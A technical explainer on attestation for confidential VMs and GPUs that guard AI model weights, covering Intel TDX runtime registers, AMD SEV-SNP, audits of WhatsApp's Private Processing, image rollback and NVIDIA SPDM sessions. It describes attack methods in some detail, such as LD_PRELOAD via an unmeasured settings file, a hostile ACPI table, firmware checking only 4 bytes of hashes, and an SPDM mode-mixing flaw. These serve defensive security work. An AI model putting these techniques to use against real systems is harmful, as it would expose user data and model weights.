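SHA-512 produces exactly 64 bytes. The label names the protocol and its version, so a quote made for one purpose can't be used for another. The verifier calculates the same hash from the nonce it sent and the public key it received, and compares the result with the hash in the quote. In the attack above, the quote would contain a hash of the VM's key while the verifier would hash the program's key, so the hashes wouldn't match.

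Each field in the hash input needs a fixed length or a length prefix. Otherwise, nonce 12 with key 345 and nonce 123 with key 45 would both join into 12345 and give the same hash.

| Contents of REPORTDATA | What a valid quote shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce only | The VM made the report after the verifier's request | The host attaches its own public key |
| Hash of the public key only | A VM with these measurements vouched for the key | The quote may be months old |
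| Hash of label, nonce and public key | The VM vouched for the key after the request | The VM's software may agree to vouch for someone else's key |

The risk in the last row comes from the image. If the VM runs a service that returns a quote over any 64 bytes an outsider sends, the hosting firm can calculate the hash with its own public key and have the VM put it in a quote. The image should build the value itself, from a key it generated. The private key also can't come with an unencrypted disk image, because the host could read it.

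### The Linux interface

Until 2025, Linux gave ordinary programs in a TDX VM no way to extend an RTMR, and RTMR3 went largely unused. Version 6.16 added a directory, `/sys/devices/virtual/misc/tdx_guest/measurements/`, with one file for each register. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2025), reading `rtmr3:sha384` returns the register's current value, and writing to it extends the register. A write must start at the beginning of the file and be exactly 48 bytes long, the size of a SHA-384 hash, or it fails with an error. The files for MRTD and MRCONFIGID are read-only.

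The program has to calculate the hash itself and write the raw bytes. The kernel will reject the hash written as text because it takes 96 characters. Writing the same hash twice extends the register twice, so if the measuring program crashes, restarts and measures the container again, RTMR3 will hold a value that nobody approved.

Xing and another Intel engineer, Kai Huang, disagreed about how useful it is to read the registers this way. Huang objected that a value read from the kernel proves nothing without the full report. Xing answered that a program inside the VM already has to trust its kernel. Both points seem right, since a local program can use the files, but the developer is outside the VM and needs the quote.

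### Keeping the log and the register in step

The new interface extends a register but doesn't write an event log. Ortiz's original proposal led to a long argument about this. James Bottomley wanted programs to pass the kernel a log entry, so that the kernel would extend the register and write the log in one operation. Programs have to share registers because there are too few to give each program its own, and if two programs write their log entries in the wrong order, the log doesn't match the register. Bottomley's approach would prevent this mismatch.

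Xing preferred to leave this to the programs, which could lock the log file while they extended the register. A malicious program could hold the lock forever or corrupt the file, but he thought a VM running such a program would be untrustworthy anyway. Bottomley asked where the file would be and who would own it. Dan Williams, another kernel developer, sided with Bottomley. In his experience, when kernel developers rely on programs to follow a rule, they later wish the kernel had enforced it.

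Qinkun Bao of Google, which had a product waiting for the feature, asked the others not to delay the work for months over a problem that TPMs also have. A September 2024 revision of Ortiz's proposal offered a compromise in which the kernel kept a log but programs could still extend a register directly. When a program did so, the log no longer matched the register, and the kernel added a line marking where it had resynchronised. The version that Linus Torvalds accepted in *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.16'* has no such log.

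Bottomley's design looks safer for a general-purpose system, where many programs may record measurements. The developer's VM can avoid most of the problem by letting a single program extend RTMR3 and keep the log. A crash between the two operations would still leave the register and the log inconsistent, and the VM should then reboot, because nothing can undo an extension of the register.

### AMD SEV-SNP has no runtime registers

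SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX, provides only a launch measurement. According to Google Cloud, on its VMs this is a SHA-384 hash that covers the virtual firmware, the layout of a few special pages, and the starting state of each virtual processor. The developer therefore needs a separate reference value for each number of virtual processors a VM might have. The hardware has no register for measuring the kernel, the container or anything else that loads later.

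On AMD's SEV, a virtual TPM has to record measurements made after launch, and its value as evidence depends on where it runs. Dionna Glaze of Google says that Confidential Space, Google's service for running confidential containers, relies on a virtual TPM from the hypervisor when it runs on SEV. The developer would then have to trust Google's hypervisor for every measurement after launch. The virtual TPM can also run inside the VM. SEV-SNP divides a VM into four privilege levels, and Cheng and colleagues describe the Linux Secure VM Service Module (SVSM), which uses these levels to provide a virtual TPM separate from the VM's operating system.

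With an SVSM, the verifier must check two sets of evidence. AMD's signed report identifies the SVSM's code, and the virtual TPM's quote gives the PCRs. The report must also include a hash of the virtual TPM's public key, or the host could substitute a quote from another virtual TPM.

Bottomley thinks Linux developers make too much of this difference. He argued in the 2025 discussion that RTMRs provide a subset of what a TPM does and that it shouldn't matter whether hardware or software provides them. The TDX module is software too, so his argument is reasonable when the virtual TPM runs in an SVSM, but it's harder to accept when the hypervisor runs it. Williams suggested building a virtual TPM on top of the RTMRs, so that programs written for TPMs would also work on TDX.

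Bottomley also warned that a TPM can switch to another hash algorithm while an RTMR is tied to SHA-384. The designers of the first TPMs thought SHA-1 would last. Linux now puts the algorithm in each register's file name, which at least leaves room for a successor to SHA-384.

### Compromise after the measurement

Like a PCR, an RTMR contains only the hashes that software submitted to it. The module doesn't scan the VM's memory or check that the measured program is still running as written. TDX prevents the host from altering instructions in the VM's private memory unnoticed, but Cheng and colleagues note that it adds no protection against an attacker who diverts a program's control flow. They leave that protection to the VM's owner, who can use existing defences such as Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology.

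Suppose the developer's VM boots and receives the key, and a crafted prompt later exploits a bug in the inference server and gives an attacker control of the VM. The registers don't change, so the attacker can request a new quote that has the approved measurements, a fresh nonce, and the attacker's own public key in REPORTDATA. If the key broker answers repeated requests from the same VM, it will send the attacker the key to the weights.

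The measuring program can block this route by extending RTMR3 with a fixed marker as soon as the key arrives. The broker accepts only the value without the marker, so a later request from the same VM fails, while customers checking the running service expect the value with the marker. Glaze mentions a related idea under discussion for Google's Kubernetes Engine, which would invalidate a register's value once a human operator has logged in to a machine. Even with the marker, the attacker can still copy the weights already in memory.

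## Deciding which measurements to accept

The verifier compares the reported measurements with reference values, which someone has to produce and keep up to date. In the example, the developer needs a reference value for each of the firmware, boot loader, kernel, container and configuration, and a new value whenever one of them changes.

### Where reference values come from

The developer can calculate reference values from source code if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Many builds aren't reproducible by default because the tools write details such as timestamps and folder names into their output. Once the builder has removed these differences, a customer can compile the image, hash it and compare the result with the published value. A match proves that the image came from that source, so the customer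 doesn't have to rely on the builder's claim.

For closed firmware, the manufacturer can publish a signed manifest, a list of the hashes it approves. NVIDIA does this for its GPU firmware and drivers. The signature proves that NVIDIA approved the listed hashes, and it is easy to check. But a manufacturer may have approved versions that an operator no longer wants. Meta, which checks its GPUs against NVIDIA's manifests, also hard-codes the firmware versions it uses in its own data centres.

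The developer can also boot a machine, read its registers and save the values. This needs no source code, and it captures details that are tedious to calculate, such as the hypervisor's description of the virtual hardware. A match with the saved values proves only that a later machine booted the same way as the first. If the first machine had malicious firmware, the hash of that firmware becomes the reference value. The developer should therefore record the boot on a machine it controls and account for every entry in the event log before saving the values.

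A real policy will probably mix these methods. The developer can calculate the values for its own boot loader, kernel and container, and record those for the virtual hardware during a test boot. The firmware is harder because the hosting firm supplies it. A manifest signed by the hosting firm proves little, because the developer is checking that firm. The developer needs either firmware it can rebuild from source or a manifest from someone it trusts more.

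### Exact hashes or rules over the event log

The simplest policy is a list of acceptable final register values. The verifier needs no event log and no software to interpret one, but the list can grow quickly. TDX records the boot loader and the partition table in the same register, so three boot loader versions and four partition layouts give 12 acceptable values. Adding a third component with two versions raises the total to 24.

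With rules, the verifier judges each entry in the replayed log separately. The same policy needs only three approved boot loader hashes and four approved partition tables, and an update adds one approved value. The rules can also accept any value for some properties, such as the amount of memory.

The host can freely choose any entry that the rules ignore. A policy should therefore reject any entry it has no rule for, even though this sometimes blocks a harmless update. Exact hashes suit the kernel and container registers of a fixed image, while rules are more useful for RTMR0, whose contents vary with the size of the VM.

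### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Private Processing is an optional WhatsApp service in which language models on Meta's servers summarise a user's messages or suggest wording. Meta aims to prevent anyone else, including itself, from reading the messages. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) describes confidential VMs on AMD SEV-SNP processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Meta owns the servers and builds the VM images, and the user's phone checks the attestation evidence. The phone connects to an "orchestrator" VM, which checks the VMs that run the models.

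SEV-SNP has no runtime registers, so Meta has each layer of software check the next:

1. The processor's launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, its command line and the initrd, a small file system that Linux starts from.
2. The initrd contains the hash of the main file system and checks it.
3. The main file system contains a package loader and an attestation agent, which check the application containers.
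4. A VM with a GPU checks the GPU's evidence and shuts down if it doesn't match.
5. For each connection, the agent generates a key pair and has the processor sign a report over the public key and the list of container measurements.

A container loads once, at boot, and changing it means resetting the VM. Nobody can swap it after the agent has measured it.

The phone accepts a measurement if Cloudflare, an outside internet company, has signed it, rather than checking it against a stored list of approved hashes. Cloudflare also records each hash with a timestamp in an append-only log that outsiders can read. Meta releases the matching binaries to researchers but keeps the models and system prompts private, logging only their hashes. The log can't prevent Meta from running a malicious image, but it should leave public evidence if Meta does.

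In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promised that independent researchers would be able to verify the system continuously. But if an image contains a security fix that a supplier has asked Meta to keep confidential, Meta may withhold the binary, typically for up to 90 days. During that time outsiders can see that the image exists but can't inspect it.

Transparency logs usually rest on a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes whose single root value depends on every entry. With the root, an outsider can check that the log contains a given entry and that nobody has altered the earlier ones. Cloudflare's log for Meta doesn't use a Merkle tree, according to a footnote in the white paper. The phone checks only Cloudflare's signature, so it couldn't detect if Cloudflare signed a hash and left it out of the log. Meta has replied that this would take two companies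 acting together, and that it plans to replace this trust with cryptographic checks.

### Two audits before launch

Meta hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to examine the system. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes Trail of Bits' review of the design, infrastructure and code, which took 12 engineer-weeks in February 2025. The reviewers had full access to the source code and counted Meta's own employees among the possible attackers, but they did not attempt physical attacks. They found no sign that Meta could read user data during processing. They reported 28 problems: 8 high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. Meta resolved 16, partly resolved 4 and left 8 unresolved. Two of the partly resolved problems were high severity: outsiders couldn't fully rebuild the images, and phones had no firm proof that a processor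 belonged to Meta.

*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, NCC Group, 2025) reports on 115 person-days of work in the first half of 2025. It lists 21 findings, of which 3 were medium risk, 14 low risk and 4 informational. Meta fixed 16 and accepted the risk of 4, and one low-risk finding was still open.

The two firms sometimes rated the same flaw very differently:

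| Flaw | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured file of environment variables | High | Low |
| Firmware patch level not checked against AMD's certificate | High | Low |
| Old images accepted indefinitely | Informational | Medium |

The difference in the first row seems to come from the attack each team had in mind. Bakos Lang and colleagues worried that someone could change network addresses unnoticed, while Hess and colleagues worked out how to run their own code through the same file. Anyone judging a system by its audit should read the attack descriptions as well as the ratings.

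### How a correct hash can mislead

**Environment variables.** Each VM read its settings from an unmeasured disk image that the host supplied. One file on it set environment variables, which are named settings that Linux passes to a program at startup. The variable `LD_PRELOAD` makes a program load a chosen library before any other. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer with access to the host could disguise a malicious program as `evil.json`, put it in a folder that the VM copied automatically, and point `LD_PRELOAD` at it. The program would run with full privileges and could replace the main service, while the phone still received the approved measurement.

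The VM now accepts only a fixed list of variables. Their values can have at most 50 characters and contain only letters, digits, dots, dashes and underscores, so they can't hold a file path, which needs a slash. Bakos Lang and colleagues had recommended attesting the whole configuration, but Meta's network settings change too often for that. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* gives the general rule that everything the VM loads should be either measured or treated as potentially hostile.

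**ACPI tables.** When a machine starts, its operating system reads ACPI tables, which describe the hardware and can contain small programs for the kernel to run. In a VM, the hypervisor supplies these tables. Meta's launch measurement didn't cover them, so a hostile hypervisor could add a table for a fake device. Hess and colleagues built such a table, with a start-up routine that wrote a chosen value to an address in the VM's memory, and confirmed from inside the VM that the value was there. An attacker could use the same method to read messages or plant code.

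AMD advised measuring the tables with a virtual TPM. Meta instead put the expected table's hash into the launch measurement and had a new boot loader check the supplied table against that hash. On TDX, the RTMRs record ACPI tables, according to the Linux kernel documentation. The developer's verifier can therefore detect a changed table, unless its rules skip those entries because they vary between VMs.

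An approved image can contain a check that has no effect. Meta's VMs verified the signed log records for models and prompts before starting the main service. When Hess and colleagues altered a file so that its hash no longer matched, the check failed with an error, but the service started anyway. The configuration required the check to run first but not to succeed. Meta fixed this. A test with correct files would never have revealed the problem, so the developer should also test with incorrect ones.

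**Hashes that omit file names.** Meta hashed a folder by hashing each file's contents and then hashing those results in alphabetical order of file name, but it didn't include the names themselves. Someone could therefore rename the files, keep their order, and have the VM load a different file as the model without changing the folder's hash. Meta left this unresolved, arguing that these folders contain no executable code. A developer can avoid the problem by packing the folder into a single archive and hashing that.

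**Self-reported patch levels.** An AMD processor signs its attestation reports with a key that depends on both the chip and its firmware version. Firmware can derive the keys for its own version and older ones, but not newer ones. The firmware writes its version in the report, and AMD's certificate for the signing key also lists the version. WhatsApp's software checked only the report, so an attacker who had compromised old firmware could enter the latest version number and pass. The software now requires the two versions to match and rejects versions below a minimum.

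At the time of the audit, outsiders couldn't rebuild Meta's VM image because its engineers compiled the firmware by hand and stored it in an internal folder. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer could replace the firmware with a version that checks only the first 4 bytes of each 32-byte hash in the boot process. This version would behave normally in tests, and its measurement would enter the public log with the next legitimate update. The engineer could then try variations of a malicious initrd until the hash of one matched those 4 bytes. That takes about 4 billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can easily do.

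Meta has since moved to automated builds from recorded source code, which makes such a swap harder to hide inside the company. By the end of the audit, outsiders still couldn't fully reproduce the images. They could study the binaries, but could easily miss a change of a few instructions in a large one.

The original attestation reports contained no nonce from the phone, so the phone couldn't tell whether a report was fresh. An attacker could have bought an AMD processor, booted the genuine image, extracted the processor's private key with a physical attack, and then used the key and the old report indefinitely on an ordinary server inside Meta's network. Each report now includes a random number from the phone's connection request. This prevents attackers from reusing old reports but not from relaying fresh ones, which a later section covers.

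### Replacing an approved image

Suppose that image 8 fixes a hole in image 7's inference server. The developer can replace one with the other as follows:

1. Build image 8, have a second party rebuild it, and publish the measurements once they match.
2. Add image 8 to the policy and keep image 7 for now.
3. Have the hosting firm start VMs from image 8, send new requests to them, and shut the old VMs down.
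4. Raise the minimum firmware and TDX module versions once the servers have the updates. Raising them earlier would lock out every server that is still waiting.
5. Remove image 7 from the policy.
6. Boot image 7 on purpose and confirm that the key broker refuses it.

While the policy accepts both images, whoever controls the host can choose the vulnerable one, image 7. A few days of overlap is reasonable for a routine update. If attackers can already exploit the vulnerability, the developer should probably remove image 7 from the policy at once and accept an outage.

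Skipping the fifth step lets the host roll back to an old image. Private Processing had this problem at first. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that phones would accept an old image indefinitely, and that a fix to the WhatsApp app could take up to three months to reach users. Meta then introduced expiry dates. In an April 2025 retest, everything expired after 90 days, but Hess and colleagues later reported a three-week limit for VM images. Meta now releases new base images weekly.

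A faster way to withdraw an image is a revocation list, a signed list of images that phones must reject. Meta publishes a new list every three hours, and each list's signature is valid for 24 hours. A hostile host could keep presenting the last list from before the withdrawal until its signature expires, so phones could still accept a withdrawn image for up to a day.

Expiry dates depend on a reliable clock, but the hypervisor normally sets a VM's clock. A host could turn the clock back to make an expired image look current. Meta's VMs now combine an authenticated time from the network with a processor counter that the hypervisor can't influence. They also compare their time and minimum firmware versions with those the phone sends, and use the later time and higher versions.

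The developer's key broker can withdraw an image faster because it checks its own policy at every request. But removing an image does not affect a VM that already has the key. The developer has to get that VM shut down, which depends on the hosting firm's cooperation.

### Updating the TDX module without a reboot

A server normally loads the TDX module from its firmware at boot, so installing a security fix used to require stopping every confidential VM on the machine. In June 2026 the kernel developer Dave Hansen submitted a change for Linux 7.2 that lets the kernel replace the module while VMs are running. Hansen (2026), in *[GIT PULL] x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1* says users want this so they can install security updates "without tearing things down and rebooting".

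The Linux kernel documentation specifies that an update must leave attestation results the same except for version numbers, so the developer's reference values for MRTD and the RTMRs remain valid. The quote has two version fields for the module. `TEE_TCB_SVN` gives the version at the VM's launch and never changes, while `TEE_TCB_SVN_2` gives the version running now. If version 5 fixes a flaw in version 4 (real version fields have several parts), the verifier may see these combinations:

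| History of the VM | `TEE_TCB_SVN` | `TEE_TCB_SVN_2` |
|---|---|---|
| Started under version 4, no update | 4 | 4 |
| Started under version 4, module then updated | 4 | 5 |
| Started under version 5 | 5 | 5 |

Whether to accept the second row depends on what the flaw allowed. The flaw is now fixed, but the host could have used it while version 4 was running, perhaps to tamper with the VM's memory. If such tampering was possible, the developer should require version 5 in both fields and have the VM restarted, which gives up the convenience of the live update. If the flaw could only crash the VM, checking the second field is enough.

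A VM that passed attestation before the update doesn't need a new key, but the verifier's earlier result still describes the old module. The verifier has to request a new quote to confirm that the host has installed the fix. The new quote can't show whether someone stole the weights before the update.

Live updates also create a new way for the module to roll back to an older version. The kernel replaces only the copy of the module in memory, so after a reboot the server loads the old version from its firmware again. A VM that starts before the kernel repeats the update will show version 4 in its quote, and only a minimum version in the policy will keep it from getting the key. When the module's update log is full, the server also has to reboot before it can take another live update, so the hosting firm still needs a plan for stopping and restarting the developer's VMs.

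## Authenticating the GPU and opening an SPDM session

A TDX quote identifies the software in the developer's VM, including the GPU driver, but not the GPU. The hypervisor controls which devices the VM finds on PCI Express, the connection between a processor and its devices. The hosting firm could present a program that imitates a GPU, a real GPU with its protections switched off, or one running old firmware with a known flaw. In all three cases, the VM's measurements would be correct, and the driver would send the weights to whatever device responded.

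### How the GPU boots

NVIDIA builds a root of trust into the GPU chip. As Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe it, the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset. NVIDIA publishes little about the steps in between. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed them for the H100, a GPU of the Hopper generation, from patents, NVIDIA's open-source driver code and a forum post by one of its engineers. Several small processors inside the GPU start in turn:

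1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) checks its own firmware from a fixed boot program. On some boards a separate security chip checks it as well.
2. The driver in the VM puts firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU, into unprotected memory and tells the FSP where to find it.
3. The FSP copies the first part of that firmware, verifies NVIDIA's signature and starts it.
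4. This first part copies the GSP's main firmware into the GPU, checks it and starts it.
5. The GSP starts SEC2, a processor that decrypts incoming data and checks signed commands.

The GSP's firmware usually comes with the driver, so it is part of the VM image that the developer approved. The hosting firm controls the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. The firm can't install firmware it wrote itself, but an old version with a valid NVIDIA signature may still start. The developer needs the GPU's measurements to detect that.

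It isn't clear which processor handles attestation. In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA said it was the FSP, but the company's patents describe SEC2 doing it. Driver code also suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, the next generation. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted chip.

### The GPU's identity and its signed report

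During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU. The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives from the burned-in secret and measurements of certain firmware, so changing that firmware produces a different attestation key. The GPU uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

The verifier follows a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the first two, for the attestation key and the identity key, and the driver supplies the other three, ending with NVIDIA's root. The verifier replaces this root with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then queries an NVIDIA service to check whether any certificate has been revoked. The hosting firm can block that connection, so a verifier that treats no response as approval could accept a GPU with a revoked certificate.

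Gu and colleagues found that the attestation report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash, and a block that identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. The verifier uses these versions to fetch two signed lists of reference values from NVIDIA, then compares the hashes with them. A mismatch may mean that someone changed the firmware or that the verifier has the wrong list for that version.

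The report also shows whether the GPU is in a debugging mode called CC DevTools. In this mode encryption works as usual, but the GPU's performance counters stay on, and an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. An inference server would still run normally, so the developer's policy has to reject the mode explicitly.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. However, software in the VM marks the GPU as ready, and a carelessly built image could do so without running the checks. The developer should therefore confirm that the approved image performs them. A VM with eight GPUs has to check eight reports, because a single bad GPU could leak its share of the weights.

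### The SPDM messages

The VM and the GPU communicate through SPDM, a protocol from DMTF, an industry body that writes hardware management standards. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) defines a requester, which sends requests, and a responder, which answers them. With NVIDIA's GPUs, the requester is in the driver inside the confidential VM and the responder is in the GSP.

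A full run has the following exchanges. Each row gives what the messages establish once the receiving side has checked them.

| Request and reply | What they carry | What the driver has learned | What the GPU has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GET_VERSION`, `VERSION` | The SPDM versions the GPU supports | Which version to use | That a requester is present |
| `GET_CAPABILITIES`, `CAPABILITIES` | Optional features and size limits | Whether the GPU offers signed measurements and encrypted sessions | The driver's features |
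| `NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS`, `ALGORITHMS` | The driver's list and the GPU's choices | Which hash, signature and encryption methods to use | The same |
| `GET_DIGESTS`, `DIGESTS`, then `GET_CERTIFICATE`, `CERTIFICATE` | Hashes of the certificate chains, then a chain | Which identity the device claims | Nothing new |
| `CHALLENGE`, `CHALLENGE_AUTH` | Nonces and a signature | That the device holds the private key for that identity | Nothing about who is asking |
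| `GET_MEASUREMENTS`, `MEASUREMENTS` | A nonce and signed measurements | The state of the GPU's firmware and settings | Nothing new |
| `KEY_EXCHANGE`, `KEY_EXCHANGE_RSP` | Two public values and a signature | That the authenticated device shares a secret with the driver | That it shares a secret with the requester |
| `FINISH`, `FINISH_RSP` | Checksums made with the new keys | That the GPU completed the handshake with the same keys | That the requester has the same keys and record of messages |

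Nothing protects the first three exchanges when they happen, so the host could alter them. The certificate chain doesn't prove the GPU's identity by itself, because certificates are public and a fake GPU could send a copy of a real GPU's chain. The first proof of identity is a signature over the driver's nonce. A requester that is about to open a session can skip `CHALLENGE`, because the key-exchange reply is signed too. The requester can also ask for measurements after the session is open.

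The verifier should open the encrypted session before requesting the measurement report, because the hosting firm could own two GPUs, one good and one bad. It could forward the request for measurements to the good GPU and everything else to the bad one. Fetching the report inside the session prevents this, because only the GPU that completed the key exchange can answer there. The verifier must also check that the same device identity signed both the report and the key exchange.

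SPDM lets a device require the requester to prove its identity as well. Without this proof, the GPU can't distinguish the developer's VM from a program run by the host. That is acceptable at the start, since the GPU doesn't yet hold any of the developer's secrets. A host program that opened its own session would not learn the VM's session keys.

The driver has to parse most of these messages before it has authenticated the device, so a fake GPU might exploit a parsing error to take over the VM without passing any check. Francis (2026), in *Rust SPDM in the Kernel*, therefore treats all SPDM data as potentially malicious, and notes that version 1.3.0 of the specification is almost 250 pages long. The programming language Rust prevents many of the memory errors that can occur in parsing. AdaCore's *NVIDIA* (2023) describes a similar effort for firmware. NVIDIA and AdaCore implemented part of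 SPDM 1.1.0 in SPARK, a language whose tools can prove that a program lacks certain errors.

### From one shared secret to separate keys

The host can read every message between the driver and the GPU, so neither side can send the other a key unencrypted. In a Diffie–Hellman exchange, each side picks a secret number, sends a value calculated from it, and combines its secret with the value it receives.

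With toy numbers, the driver picks 7 and sends 2^7 mod 101 = 27. The GPU picks 10 and sends 2^10 mod 101 = 14. The driver calculates 14^7 mod 101 and the GPU calculates 27^10 mod 101, and both get 6. The host sees 27 and 14 but not the secret numbers 7 and 10. It could find them by trial here, but not with numbers as large as those used in practice.

A host that replaces both public values could establish one secret with the driver and another with the GPU, then decrypt and re-encrypt all traffic between them. The driver would reject the replacement because the GPU's signature covers both values.

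SPDM doesn't encrypt data with the shared secret directly. It feeds the secret into HKDF, a standard method for deriving several keys from one secret. HKDF has an Extract step, which produces a uniform secret, and an Expand step, which derives separate outputs from different labels. In slightly simplified form:

handshake secret = Extract(salt, shared secret)

driver-to-GPU handshake secret = Expand(handshake secret, "req hs data" || TH1)

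GPU-to-driver handshake secret = Expand(handshake secret, "rsp hs data" || TH1)

TH1 is a hash of the transcript, the record of the messages so far. It covers the three opening exchanges, the certificate chain and the key exchange. The sides use the handshake secrets to protect and check the `FINISH` messages. They then derive a master secret from the handshake secret, and from it the secrets for ordinary data:

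driver-to-GPU data secret = Expand(master secret, "req app data" || TH2)

GPU-to-driver data secret = Expand(master secret, "rsp app data" || TH2)

TH2 also covers the `FINISH` messages. A further Expand step turns each of these secrets into an encryption key and a starting value for the cipher. Each direction has its own key, so if the host sends the driver's own message back to it, the message fails its integrity check. With a shared key, the driver might accept that message as coming from the GPU.

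### Why a downgrade shows up in the transcript

In a downgrade attack, an attacker alters the opening messages so that both sides agree on a weaker option than they would have chosen. For example, if the driver offers SHA-384 and SHA-256, the host could delete SHA-384 from the list before it reaches the GPU.

| Message | Driver's record | GPU's record |
|---|---|---|
| Hash algorithms offered | SHA-384, SHA-256 | SHA-256 |
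| Hash algorithm chosen | SHA-256 | SHA-256 |

Both sides accept the choice, and the session continues until `KEY_EXCHANGE_RSP`, in which the GPU signs a hash of its own record. The driver checks the signature against a hash of its record, and the check fails because the two records differ. To hide the change, the host would have to forge the GPU's signature. The same check detects a host that removes a newer SPDM version from the GPU's reply.

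This protection works only if the attacker can't break the weaker option during the handshake. If the driver offered an algorithm whose signatures an attacker could forge, the attacker could also forge the signature over the transcript, so the driver should not offer weak algorithms. The records also match when a GPU really supports only an old version, so the developer needs to set a minimum version in the policy as well.

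### The keys on an NVIDIA GPU

The GPU has to protect several kinds of traffic, and Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA derives a separate set of keys for each from the SPDM session's master secret. On an H100 this gives 44 keys:

| Processor in the GPU | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Management commands, small memory transfers and fault reports | 6 |
| SEC2 | Commands that start work or erase memory, and data sent to SEC2 | 6 |
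| Eight logical copy engines | Bulk data in each direction, with separate keys for applications and the kernel | 32 |

The weights should travel through the copy engines, which move large blocks of data and have encryption hardware. The encrypted data passes through bounce buffers, memory that the host can also read. SPDM can also deliver keys for IDE, which encrypts data in the link hardware.

If the driver unloads, the VM loses its session keys, and the GPU won't open another session until a reset has erased its memory. NVIDIA's background program `nvidia-persistenced` keeps the driver loaded. Without it, a GPU that passed attestation at boot may become unusable as soon as the first program exits, which can be mistaken for an attack.

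### What an independent study could and couldn't see

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University also tested how well these keys protect the traffic. They attached one H100 to a confidential VM on an AMD server, added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, and inspected the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile host would. NVIDIA's CUDA software, which applications use to run programs on the GPU, is closed-source, so they recorded its calls to the OpenSSL encryption library by substituting a modified copy of that library.

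The first test covered the GPU's control registers, which a host can normally read and write. It read the whole 16 MB register window in 4-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned values. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether those 1,042 are harmless.

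The researchers then traced six paths between the VM and the GPU:

| Path | Protection they observed | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Management commands to the GSP | Encrypted contents | Headers and queue positions, which the host can read and might alter to repeat, reorder or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted contents | Timing, which may reveal the size of larger transfers |
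| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted contents | A counter that shows when a fault occurs |
| Unified memory, which moves data between VM and GPU automatically | Encrypted commands, after a signed setup | Queue positions and completion signals used during setup |
| Erasing freed GPU memory | Signed commands | The commands themselves, and completion signals that the host can alter |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the software is closed | Unknown |

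Nertney and Mandakolathur write that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. The study found that most contents were encrypted but the surrounding metadata was not. The exposed metadata could reveal patterns of activity, and in some cases a host might interfere with the GPU's work. The erasure path looks the most worrying, because a false completion signal might cause the driver to treat memory as wiped when the GPU hadn't wiped it. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, which may be why its completion signals have no protection. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata too.

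None of the confirmed leaks exposed weights or prompts. But the weights travel over the CUDA path, which the researchers could inspect least. They saw CUDA fetch the keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, which is consistent with encrypted transfers, and inferred the rest from what a secure design would need. The developer therefore relies on NVIDIA for the security of the path that matters most. The tests covered only one H100, so they don't show how Blackwell or a group of GPUs behaves.

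### Formal analysis of the protocol

A protocol can be insecure even if every implementation follows it exactly. In *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, Cremers, Dax and Naska (2023) built the first formal models of the three modes of SPDM 1.2.1. A formal model describes the protocol as precise rules so that a program can search for attacks. The modeled attacker can usually read, block, change and invent messages, but can't break the cryptography.

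The same researchers later modelled the modes together in Tamarin, a program that finds either an attack or a proof that none exists within the model. Tamarin found an attack that mixes two ways of opening a session. One is the Diffie–Hellman exchange, which ends with `FINISH`. The other uses a secret key that both sides already hold, starting with `PSK_EXCHANGE` and ending with `PSK_FINISH`. The requester proves its identity by knowing this pre-shared key.

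The attacker starts with `KEY_EXCHANGE`, which requires no credentials, and establishes a shared Diffie–Hellman secret with the device. The attacker then sends `PSK_FINISH` instead of `FINISH`. `PSK_FINISH` requires only a checksum made with the session's keys, which the attacker now has, so a vulnerable device accepts the session as if the attacker knew the pre-shared key.

The researchers carried out the attack on DMTF's *libspdm*, the reference implementation of SPDM, and DMTF rated the flaw critical. The fix makes a device reject a finishing message unless it belongs to the exchange that opened the session. The researchers then used Tamarin to prove that the corrected protocol has no such attacks between modes. DMTF adopted the fix in the code and the standard. Its change log for version 1.3 also lists a different salt for pre-shared-key sessions, which further separates their keys from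 those of Diffie–Hellman sessions.

The flaw lets an impostor pose as an authorised requester but doesn't let a fake GPU pose as a real one, so it is less serious for the developer than for someone whose devices rely on pre-shared keys to control access. A device is exposed only if it accepts both kinds of session and requires the requester to authenticate. Its capability flags show which kinds it accepts. The proof covers the protocol but not NVIDIA's closed firmware, which could implement it incorrectly.

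### Which version to expect

DMTF published SPDM 1.4 in May 2025. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) lists new support for quantum-resistant algorithms and for separate banks of certificates on devices that support several signature algorithms. Version 1.4 also lets the responder end a session, which previously only the requester could do. The changes in version 1.3, from 2023, are more useful for attestation. They let a device notify the requester when a measurement changes and provide a log of the individual measurements behind an extended hash, similar to a TPM's event log.

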